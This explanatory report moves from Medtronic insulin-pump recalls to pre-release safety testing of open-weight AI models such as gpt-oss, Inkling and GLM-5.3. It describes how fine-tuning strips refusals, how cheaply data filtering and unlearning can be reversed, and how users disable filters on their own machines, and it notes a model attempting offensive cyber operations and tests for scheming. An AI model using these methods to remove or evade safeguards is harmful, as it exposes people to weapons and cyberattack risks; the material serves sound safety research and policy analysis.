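Medtronic concluded that it could not update the 508 or the vulnerable Paradigm pumps to address the flaw, although some Paradigm pumps with later software did not have it. In *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019), the FDA told patients to switch to a better-protected model, and Medtronic offered alternative pumps. An estimated 4,000 people in the United States were using the affected pumps.

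The advice on insulin pumps differed from the FDA's pacemaker advice mostly because the remedies differed. In both cases an attacker had to be nearby and skilled, and nobody had reported any harm. A patient can switch pumps without surgery, though a new one requires a prescription and some learning. The small risk of attack was enough to justify that trouble, but not an operation to replace a pacemaker.

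The newer pumps also had flaws. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026) lists 18 FDA warnings between 2013 and January 2025, including one in September 2022 about the MiniMed 600 series, which the 2019 flaw had not affected. Switching to a newer pump was still worthwhile, as it was with the newer iPhones.

### Protecting a device that keeps its flaw

The FDA advised patients waiting for a new pump to keep their current pump and its accessories within their control and to connect only Medtronic's own devices and software. It also advised them to unplug the USB device from the computer when they weren't using it and to keep the pump's serial number private. They should watch their blood sugar closely and immediately cancel any dose they had not asked for.

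These compensating controls are weaker than Apple's Secure Enclave or Cisco's disabled recovery mode, because most of them depend on the patient. Watching for unexpected doses does not prevent an attack, and it works only while the patient is awake and paying attention. It also catches ordinary malfunctions.

Menon notes that the FDA's 2018 notice offered patients the option of having the radio turned off if their defibrillators could not take the update. This closes the route an attacker would use, but it also ends the wireless home monitoring that might alert a doctor to a problem early. Doctors had done much the same for Dick Cheney, then US vice-president, in 2007. He was a more likely target than most heart patients, and probably had less need of a home monitor to get a doctor's attention.

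In August 2018 Medtronic began a separate recall of the optional remote controls for these pumps, and expanded it in October 2021. The recall first covered just over 1,100 remotes in the United States. In November 2019 the FDA put it in Class I, the most serious category, while the pump recall was Class II. An earlier government warning about the 508 had described a way to trigger doses that worked only if the owner had turned on certain optional settings.

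Patients could easily remove one risk by giving up the remote, and they could still keep the pump. The other risk remained, and Medtronic later told patients that they still needed to take precautions with the pump even if they had returned the remote.

### The second notice

In January 2023, three and a half years after its first letter, Medtronic wrote to pump users again. Its new letter, *URGENT* (2023), says that the risk had not changed and that the company wanted to be sure all active users knew about it. Medtronic asked everyone to return a confirmation form, including people who had answered in 2019.

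That request suggests that the first round of replies had not given Medtronic a reliable list of who was still using the pumps. Some users may never have received the letter, and others may have understood it and kept their pumps, which the recall allowed. A second letter helps only the first group, and outsiders can't tell from it how large either group was.

Old products are hard to keep track of. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Medtronic MiniMed Paradigm Model MMT523 Insulin Pump* (2020) records that Medtronic had distributed 23,221 units of that one model in the United States, almost six times the estimated number of patients using all the affected models. Most of the unused pumps were presumably in drawers or landfills by 2019. But an unused pump still works, and its owner can sell it or give it to someone whose name Medtronic does not have. The FDA's entry still lists the recall as open.

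The advice had also softened. In 2019 the FDA said patients should switch pumps. In 2023 Medtronic told patients that the issue did not require them to replace their pumps as long as they followed the precautions, although it was about to discontinue both lines that April. A patient who had ignored the 2019 advice could reasonably take the 2023 letter as permission to keep using the pump.

### Patients who wanted the old pumps

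Some people with type 1 diabetes wanted these pumps because of the flaw. With an ordinary pump, the user has to keep adjusting the dose as blood sugar rises and falls, which is tiring by day and nearly impossible during sleep. The old Medtronic pumps accepted commands from almost any device that used the right radio signals, so a small computer could read a glucose sensor and adjust the insulin every few minutes. OpenAPS, a volunteer project that Dana Lewis and Scott Leibrand helped found, published a design for such a system in 2015. In April 2019, two months before the recall, Sarah Zhang reported in *The Atlantic* that patients were searching online for second-hand pumps that worked with these systems.

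They looked for particular software versions. On the Paradigm 523 and 723, for example, they needed version 2.4A or lower, the same range that Medtronic later recalled.

For these patients the recall was a poor trade, because they would give up better blood sugar control every night to avoid an attack that nobody had reported. As a precaution, Medtronic also told patients not to connect other companies' devices or use software it had not authorised, which ruled out the use for which they had bought the pump.

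Regulators had not reviewed the home-built systems, which had risks of their own. In May 2019 the FDA warned patients against unauthorised combinations of diabetes devices after someone using one received too much insulin and needed medical treatment. A pump that accepts commands from its owner's computer without checking who sent them will also accept commands from a stranger's computer.

Medtronic could in principle have built a pump that gave its owner a private key, so that it accepted commands from computers the owner had approved and rejected all others. Patients would then have had no reason to prefer the insecure version. Without such a pump, a recall that relied on voluntary exchange was least likely to succeed with the people who used the open radio link every day.

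## Open-weight releases tested before publication

A developer that publishes model weights cannot write to its users as Medtronic did, so it needs to find a dangerous ability before publication to do much about it. Three developers have described what they did before publishing their models' weights: OpenAI for gpt-oss in August 2025, Thinking Machines for Inkling in July 2026 and the Chinese company Z.ai for GLM-5.3 in August 2026. They differed in how hard they tried to find out what a hostile user could do with the model, and in how much of the evidence they made public.

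### Testing what an attacker could make

Developers of earlier open-weight models usually estimated the risk of misuse by sending harmful requests to the finished model and counting its refusals. In the OpenAI study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this tests only the released version. Attackers can fine-tune that version until it stops refusing, or train it further in the subject they care about.

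A model can score very differently after fine-tuning. One of OpenAI's tests consists of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning it scored above the researchers' estimate for human experts. Testing only the released model would have understated what it could do once fine-tuned.

OpenAI therefore ran a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which a developer trains its own model for harmful tasks to see how capable an attacker could make it. The researchers assumed the attacker had technical experts, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Microsoft had also set a budget for its imagined attacker when it designed the Xbox One, though only about $600. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling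 Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave such assumptions unstated, which makes their results hard to interpret or compare.

OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, and the researchers tested the larger one on biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety policy also tracked a third danger, a model's ability to improve AI systems, but the researchers thought gpt-oss was too far from a worrying level for fine-tuning to get it there. The policy rates a capability as High if it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

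The main comparison was with o3, a leading hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below High in both domains. In biology, fine-tuning improved gpt-oss's results considerably, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It still beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four tests, by one point. SecureBio, a non-profit that ran separate tests with OpenAI, found the two models about equal on average. The fine-tuned model was also still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

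In cybersecurity, the extra training made almost no difference. gpt-oss stayed below o3 on problems from hacking competitions, and neither model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. The original model had never refused in these tests, so the training had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, misused tools and gave up on promising approaches. The result was reassuring about gpt-oss, but developers work hard to fix these weaknesses in each new model.

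The researchers also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models. In biology the fine-tuned version was generally the strongest, about 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 in SecureBio's tests. But they had not fine-tuned the other models, which might have caught up with the same training. An existing open model usually scored as well as the released version of gpt-oss, or nearly as well. The researchers concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do with open models in biology but would not add substantially to it. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

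The comparison with o3 can mislead because OpenAI hosted o3 and could monitor its users or withdraw it. A downloadable model with the same abilities is riskier. The comparison is useful only because OpenAI had judged o3's abilities to be below High even without those controls. The margin in biology may not have been wide, since OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT Agent product as High.

The researchers acknowledged that they might not have found the model's real limit. Their training data was fairly small, they gave the model only simple tools, and they did not try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. But they had OpenAI's own training methods and knew exactly how the company had built the model, advantages that few attackers would have. Those advantages don't make up for later progress, because attackers will still have the 2025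 weights when they have better methods than anyone had in 2025.

### Open models a year later

Open-weight models have advanced so much since gpt-oss that its cybersecurity results are a poor guide to the abilities of current ones. In July 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, completed an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June. CAISI found the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model that Anthropic had released in February. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reached the same conclusion on its narrower cyber tasks. On this evidence, the best open model was about four months behind a hosted model that had recently been among the best available.

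Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, then did better than GLM-5.2 on the same preliminary cyber tests. According to CAISI, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations during the evaluation.

Wallace and colleagues found that every model they tested was well below High in cybersecurity. A developer in 2026 can't assume this of a new model, but it can more easily show that the model adds little to what people can already download, because the available models have become much more capable. Thinking Machines relied mainly on the argument that its model added little.

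### Inkling and its outside testers

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released its model Inkling on 15 July 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use and alter it. Inkling accepts text, images and sound, and has 975 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. Two weeks later the company released a smaller version, Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of testing: its own evaluations, tests by four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study.

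The company's own evaluations had three parts. The first tested what the model knew about offensive cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether it could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered misuse more broadly, including cases where the model could use tools and act for the user. The third paired harmful requests with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound. The harmless requests were included to check that the model still answers when it should, since a model can pass many safety tests by refusing everything. Inkling's results in all three parts were similar to those of other open-weight models.

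The outside organisations had early access to the model and divided the work by subject:

| Organisation | What it examined |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse, measured against the behaviour Thinking Machines had specified |
| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users, including suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber capabilities |
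| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and whether the model recognises that someone is testing it |

Testing before publication found no capability in Inkling that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open models allow. It also did not find Inkling's safeguards to be meaningfully weaker than those of its rivals.

Dividing the work this way covers many subjects, but few of them are checked by more than one team. If the four organisations each kept to their own subjects, only one outside team looked for dangerous biological or cyber abilities. One team can easily miss a flaw in a model, as it can in a chip.

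For the fine-tuning study, Thinking Machines modified both models to comply with harmful requests, then ran its own tests for dangerous capabilities. The modified models gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks and stayed comparable to existing open models. The company concluded that refusals are not a durable safeguard for open weights, and that removing them in this case did not reveal much more capability.

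Thinking Machines' test appears to have been narrower than OpenAI's. OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals and then trained the model to be as capable as possible in each dangerous domain. Thinking Machines describes only removing refusals, although it calls the study an attempt to elicit worst-case capabilities. The difference may not matter much in biology, where much of gpt-oss's improvement came from removing its refusals. It could matter more in cybersecurity, where GLM-5.3 was soon an example of what further training could do.

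The published evidence is also thinner. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that the company tested versions with refusals suppressed to estimate the model's underlying capability, and found no risk of material uplift, meaning significant extra help to someone trying to do harm. The card gives scores only for the model as released, not for those versions. On the adversarial part of FORTRESS, a benchmark of harmful requests, Inkling scored 78 per cent, while the five other open models in the comparison scored between 36 and just under 78 per cent. Wallace and colleagues considered this kind of result insufficient by itself. The card acknowledges that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests framed indirectly or as role-play, and it recommends adding filters, which a malicious user would leave out.

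Inkling's size limits who can run it. According to the card, the full version needs about two terabytes of graphics memory, which means at least eight very expensive processors. The smaller model, Inkling-Small, is easier to run. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) lists a compressed version that runs on a single processor of the same type, and Inkling-Small is slightly better than the large model on some coding tests. The company tested Inkling-Small in the same way and reached the same conclusion.

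### Why little marginal risk was enough

Thinking Machines published Inkling because it expected little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. People could already download models at least as capable in the dangerous domains, and defenders already had to deal with them.

The company called this finding important but not sufficient. It also considered whether Inkling might make an existing ability easier to use, for instance because it handles images and sound or is easy to customise. This was sensible, since two models with the same test scores can require very different levels of skill to use.

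Thinking Machines proposes releasing more capable models in stages. Vetted defenders would get the hosted model first to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Some of them could then fine-tune the model on the company's computers, and vetted safety researchers could examine its internal workings. The public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights, and the process could stop at any stage. The company compares the early stages to the private warning security researchers give a manufacturer before publishing a flaw.

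The middle stage is useful because the operator can still watch for misuse and withdraw access. Thinking Machines sells this kind of access through its fine-tuning service, Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to recommend the stage. The company has not yet decided what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage or prevent it from doing so, and plans to publish a fuller framework. Without such rules, a developer under pressure from competitors can simply decide that the evidence is good enough.

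### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that cyber capability developed faster than the company expected as it scaled up training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai seems to have been surprised by how much better the model also became at exploiting them.

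The table gives some of the scores Z.ai reported. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws in software and confirm they are real, and ExploitBench tests whether it can turn a flaw into a working attack. Anthropic gives only vetted organisations access to Mythos 5.

| Model | Access | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open weights | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Open weights | 80.0% | 32.2% |
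| GLM-5.3 | Open weights after a delay | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| Mythos 5 | Vetted organisations only | 83.8% | 78.0% |

How small GLM-5.3's marginal risk looks depends on which model it is compared with. It was well behind Mythos 5 at building attacks, so it did not advance what the best AI systems could do. But few attackers can use Mythos 5, while anyone could already download Kimi K3, and GLM-5.3 scored 22 points higher than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. This is a clear example of Zhang's warning that marginal-risk comparisons can mislead when developers don't share a baseline. Other open models seem the fairer comparison for a model that anyone will be able to run without supervision. By that standard, GLM-5.3 could not have passed on the grounds Thinking Machines gave for Inkling.

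Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training. People had been able to download GLM-5.2 since June, so Z.ai had in effect shown how much more dangerous a capable developer could make a published model. Few attackers have Z.ai's resources, but anyone running a worst-case test of GLM-5.2 would have needed to anticipate roughly this result. When OpenAI tried to improve gpt-oss's cyber skills a year earlier, they hardly improved.

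Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it completed safety assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights.

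Accounts of who got access first differ slightly. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai planned to start with selected launch partners and widen access later, reserving the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Axios also described a programme that gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. SiliconANGLE reported around the launch that the model was already available through Z.ai's coding subscription, which DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* listed as starting at $18 a month. Subscribers could probably use the model with its safeguards on while the partners tested what those safeguards blocked. If so, partners and subscribers got access at about the same time, and everyone else got it later.

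Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, quotes the company as saying that it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's advanced cyber abilities. The model card gives detailed scores for coding and hacking, but it includes no results from that evaluation and doesn't mention a worst-case fine-tuning test.

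Z.ai first let people try the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash online under the name Ox Alpha, without saying what model it was. It released the weights when it revealed the model's identity, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). The larger model's weights came out a day or so later.

Two weeks is a short time for this kind of work. fail0verflow gave Google 90 days' warning of the Tegra flaw, and Raspberry Pi's contest produced no winner in its first month. The partners may have found the most obvious problems. If the delay was also meant to let defenders prepare, they had two weeks to use the model to find flaws in their software, write fixes and get users to install them. Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws by the time of the announcement, so there were many to fix.

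Publication also removed much of the protection Z.ai had described. The company had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is in the weights, and users can try to undo it. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model. Its verified-user programme could therefore limit access to the sensitive functions for only two weeks.

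The new licence adds one condition, that an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion must undergo a security review before it offers GLM-5.3 to others as a hosted service. This might encourage large cloud companies to be careful, but it does not apply to small criminal groups, which would ignore a licence anyway.

There was also a good argument for publishing, because defenders who run an open model can examine an attack without asking the developer for permission. In July the software company Hugging Face investigated a breach of its systems by OpenAI's models. The safeguards on leading American models kept them from helping, so the company used the open model GLM-5.2 instead.

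Competitors and officials disagreed about how alarming such models were. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with cyber skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He was criticising a rival's product, though his company had also just learned from the Hugging Face breach how much damage such skills can do. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites a more reassuring result from July, when the US and UK institutes tested Kimi K3. Kimi K3 failed to run arbitrary code on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so on about 20. But by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was considerably better at exploitation than Kimi K3.

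### A lower threshold for open weights

After the release of GLM-5.3, Concordia AI and Z.ai published rules for decisions about releasing model weights. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower capability level than a hosted one.

They give three reasons. The developer of a hosted model can reduce some risk with filters, monitoring and account bans, but it loses those controls when it publishes the weights. Publication also gives the model to every kind of attacker, including unskilled users, who don't have to remove the safeguards because one competent team can do it and post the result. Finally, the measured capability of an open model understates what people will be able to do with it after further training, so a developer should judge it by the most that a well-resourced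 group could achieve.

A fourth consideration, which Tse and colleagues call societal resilience, can raise or lower the threshold. It is a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. A model that is too dangerous to publish now might be acceptable once software makers have fixed the flaws it can find. Open weights can help by giving defenders better tools, but only if defences improve faster than attacks.

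The framework sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after others have modified the model | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of the effects |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further protections | Release in stages or restrict access, for example to vetted researchers or a hosted service |
| Red | Unacceptable because the model crosses a defined limit | Suspend or postpone release and evaluate again |

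A developer may learn only after publication that a model belongs in the red zone. Tse and colleagues advise that the response then has to come from the wider ecosystem, since nobody can reverse the release. A mistaken green rating is therefore much more serious than a mistaken yellow one, which the developer can correct by publishing later.

The rule is sound, but the framework does not specify how much lower the threshold should be, so two developers who accept the rule could test the same model and reach opposite decisions. Tse and colleagues are firmer about testing. They consider worst-case fine-tuning tests necessary before any open-weight release, and they want the most intensive evaluation, including outside audits, for open models that exceed the best closed ones.

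The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, in which Z.ai gave access to vetted partners first, then more broadly, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations. Three of the framework's contributors work for Z.ai, so this is partly the company's account of its own conduct. The framework does not assign the model to a zone. The delay and the partner programme resemble the treatment for yellow, and full publication is the treatment for green. If the model moved from yellow to green in two weeks, either the tests showed that the risk was lower than Z.ai had feared or the new safeguards reduced it. Safeguards that users can remove would not justify the move, and outsiders can't judge whether the risk was lower than feared without the test results.

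### Small increases that add up

The main objection to marginal-risk reasoning is that each release changes the baseline for the next. Suppose developers agree to publish a model only if it is at most 5 per cent more capable of harm than the best open model already available. After 15 releases that each just pass this test, the best open model would be about twice as capable of harm as at the start (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08), although no developer took a large step.

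Wallace and colleagues themselves warned in their study of gpt-oss that a series of releases could push open models to a dangerous level without any clear jump. They advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend and ask whether it should change the threshold for release.

A defender of marginal-risk reasoning can reply that it fits the decision a single developer faces. If equally capable models are already available, withholding another one protects almost nobody and denies researchers and small companies its benefits. On this view, the accumulated danger is a reason to set a fixed upper limit for everyone, but not to block a model that adds no further danger.

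This reply is convincing for a model like Inkling, which was behind several open models when it came out. It is weaker for leading open models, because they set the baseline for other releases. Now that people can download GLM-5.3, another developer could publish a model that scores 55 per cent on ExploitBench and truthfully report that it adds almost nothing to what is already available. The same model would score more than 30 points higher than GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open model in June.

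A fixed limit would stop this drift only if every leading developer observed it, since one release above the limit makes the capability available to everyone. Without that, a developer could report two comparisons before each release, one with the best current open model to show what the release adds, and one with the best open model from a fixed earlier date to show how much capability the whole series of releases has added since then.

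## Protections that remain once weights are public

Because testing can't catch every flaw, a published model also needs compensating controls. The developer can build some into the weights before release, and companies that host or distribute the model can add others. A third kind protects the targets an attacker might use the model against.

### Leaving knowledge out of the weights

Users can easily undo both refusal training and current unlearning methods, which try to erase knowledge from a finished model. Fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning, according to *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

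A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. If the developer filters documents on a dangerous subject out of the training data before this stage, the model never learns that subject. An attacker then has to teach it the subject, which should take more work than getting it to stop refusing.

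O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, using biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They compiled a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject and flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The stricter filter discarded every flagged document, about 8 to 9 per cent of the total. In the milder version, the researchers put back the flagged documents from the last stage of training that a small classifier judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training.

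They then trained several models from scratch, some on filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Measuring what the models had failed to learn was surprisingly hard, because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent on the standard multiple-choice test. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately, without comparing them, and there the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss from filtering on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

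Next they attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the missing biology. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training (a step is one adjustment of the weights), more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful material. This is an advantage because most people who fine-tune a model don't want to make it dangerous and may not notice if they have.

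The filter does not stop a model from using information supplied with the question. When the researchers included a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models did well. A user could do the same by pasting in a paper or connecting the model to a search tool. Circuit breaking helped against this and could be combined with filtering, but no combination of defences worked against fine-tuning and supplied text together.

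O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model with a search tool might add little, because the user could read the search results without it. The model seems likely to help a novice more, since a novice may not know what to search for or how to combine the results. But a model with filtered training data may have the same difficulty. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and suggest that the same may be true of models. They knew of no test of this in large models. If they are right, filtering still gives some protection when the model can search.

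### Evidence for and against filtering

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give filtering independent support. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual medical tokens from the training data and kept the rest of the text. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text about as badly as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they discarded whole documents instead, the equivalent was about 1/30 of the compute. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging because the models that cause most concern are far larger than these. Filtering was also ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

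The main challenge is that attackers may be able to overcome that resistance cheaply. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one run of the attack in *Deep Ignorance* takes about ten hours on a modern AI processor, or $50. They conclude that someone with suitable training text could reverse the safeguard for less than $100.

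O'Brien and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands, but they expect the training text to be harder to obtain. The collection they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Text on how to make an actual weapon might be even harder to assemble, because few people have the expertise to write or select it.

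Maiwald and colleagues examined a field where attackers don't have this problem. Protein language models learn from protein sequences much as ordinary language models learn from text, and biologists use them to predict, for example, the effect of a mutation. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters and left viral proteins out of the training data. The larger models were clearly worse at viral proteins but performed about as well on others. But most of the withheld sequences are public, and fine-tuning on them restored nearly all the lost performance. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor and cost $47 to $79.

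The cost rose with the size of the model, so it might become a serious obstacle for much larger ones. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself and that controlling access to the models or the sequences may also be necessary. One of their results supports controlling the sequences, because the models became good at a particular family of viruses only with data from that family.

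In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make knowledge filtered out of a model's training data harder to teach it later. They removed medical documents from the data, then after every 50 ordinary training steps took one step that made the model worse at predicting text from some of those documents. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to make a model with about a billion parameters predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did, compared with 0.1 million tokens after filtering alone. Performance on other subjects fell only slightly, though it fell more in biology, the subject closest to medicine.

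Even after a twentyfold improvement, training a model of this size on 2.09 million tokens takes under a minute and costs a few cents at the processor speed and price that Maiwald and colleagues assume. The figure for filtering alone is thousands of times smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies used different models and measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a model predicts medical writing, and a model can probably pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it can answer hard questions about them. Still, a developer cannot show that its safeguard is hard to remove by reporting only how many times harder removal has become.

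Filtering also makes a model less useful to legitimate users, such as vaccine developers who need it to know virology. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) address this in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* by adding a small module to the model for each sensitive subject. During training, text on virology always adjusts the virology module but adjusts the shared part of the model only some of the time, so the specialised knowledge collects mostly in the module. A developer could publish the weights without that module and run the complete model on its own computers for vetted researchers.

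In models with up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering. But the researchers tested this against only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, and they expect an attacker with more data or computing power to recover part of the ability. The method therefore reduces what developers sacrifice by filtering, but it doesn't make the protection much more durable.

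Filtering is poorly suited to hacking, the ability that caused most concern in GLM-5.3. Defending a system takes much of the same knowledge as attacking it, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two. Z.ai also gave GLM-5.3 much of its skill through practice after pretraining, so removing documents beforehand might not have kept the model from learning to hack. Even in biology, the results depend on how the developer filters, and Casper and colleagues cite gpt-oss as a case where filtering was ineffective.

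Filtering also does not work well on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained on data without toxic text was not consistently harder to make harmful than an unfiltered one. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get from only a few documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply.

### Hosts and distribution platforms

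Many people who use an open-weight model never download it. The largest models, such as Inkling, need very expensive hardware, so most users pay a company to run the model or use a product built on it. The company running the model can screen requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, just as the operator of a closed model can.

These controls bind only the company's own customers. If the company closes someone's account, that person can move to a less careful host or download the weights. Casper and colleagues call it trivial for anyone who holds the weights to disable an external filter. Tse and colleagues still recommend that developers release filters with their models, because filters prevent accidents, deter unsophisticated users, and give companies a starting point for their own. These benefits are modest, but accidental harm is probably much more common than deliberate attack.

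Governments have the same trouble reaching people who run their own copies. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. A similar order to Z.ai could at most have closed the company's own service and download page. By then, anyone who wanted the weights of GLM-5.2, an earlier model, might already have had them.

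Distribution platforms such as Hugging Face can remove copies of a model that have been altered to disable its safeguards. This helps because most people who want a model without safeguards will look for one that others have already altered. Casper and colleagues write that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. If platforms took these down promptly, an unskilled user would have to find a private source or do the fine-tuning themselves.

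Platforms struggle to do this reliably because they host an enormous number of models and testing each one is expensive. Researchers have developed ways to infer from a model's weights which earlier model it came from, and developers can hide an identifying mark in the weights. Either method would help a platform find models derived from one it was worried about. But most derived models are harmless, so someone would still have to examine them, and a determined person can defeat both methods. Tse and colleagues add that restrictions on use often disappear when someone alters a model and re-uploads it under another name.

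| Control | Whom it binds | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A host's filters and monitoring | The host's customers | People who run their own copy or choose a laxer host |
| Safeguards in a product built on the model | Users of that product | People who use the model directly |
| A platform's removal of altered copies | People who upload or download there | People who already have a copy, share one privately or alter their own |

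The last group in the table can be very large. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote.

### When the attacker owns the machine

Stealing a locked iPhone doesn't give a thief full control of it. Even with a boot ROM exploit, the thief has to get past the Secure Enclave, which protects the keys to the owner's data and limits passcode guesses.

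Someone who runs an open-weight model faces no such obstacle. A filter is a program on the user's machine, so the user can delete it or never install it. If a program reports misuse to the developer, the user can disconnect the machine from the internet. If fine-tuning ruins the model, the user can reload the original file and try again as often as necessary. Most importantly, the developer has given the user everything the model needs to work, whereas the phone thief lacks a key.

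Developers could try to recreate the phone's advantage. One proposal is to tie a model to secure chips that run only approved versions, which is called hardware locking. This needs specialised hardware, and Casper and colleagues think it could help only in niche applications. Another proposal is to keep some of the model's layers on the developer's server, but attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and nobody knows how much of a large model a developer would have to withhold. A third is to publish the model in encrypted form and have it compute on encrypted requests. Existing tools can do this only for models with tens of millions of parameters, whereas Inkling has 975 billion.

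All these methods also prevent users from running the complete model independently, which is what people value in open weights. Casper and colleagues therefore treat the methods as possible steps before a full release.

This is why filtering the training data, despite its limits, is the most promising protection inside the weights. It leaves no safeguard for a user to remove, so the user has to find the missing material elsewhere. Filtering is closer to turning off the radio in a heart implant than to protecting the radio with a password, because it takes a capability away from everyone.

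Bengio and colleagues recommend using several protections at once because each one is flawed. If three protections each stop 80 per cent of attempts, and they fail independently, only 0.8 per cent of attempts get past all three (0.2³ = 0.008). But if two of them are filters on the attacker's own machine, the attacker can remove them, and 20 per cent of attempts get through. A developer counting its safeguards before publishing the weights should therefore leave out any that the user can switch off.

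### Protecting the likely targets

Protections outside the model do not depend on which model an attacker has or whether its safeguards are intact. Tse and colleagues list several under societal resilience, including stronger defences for computer systems and compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

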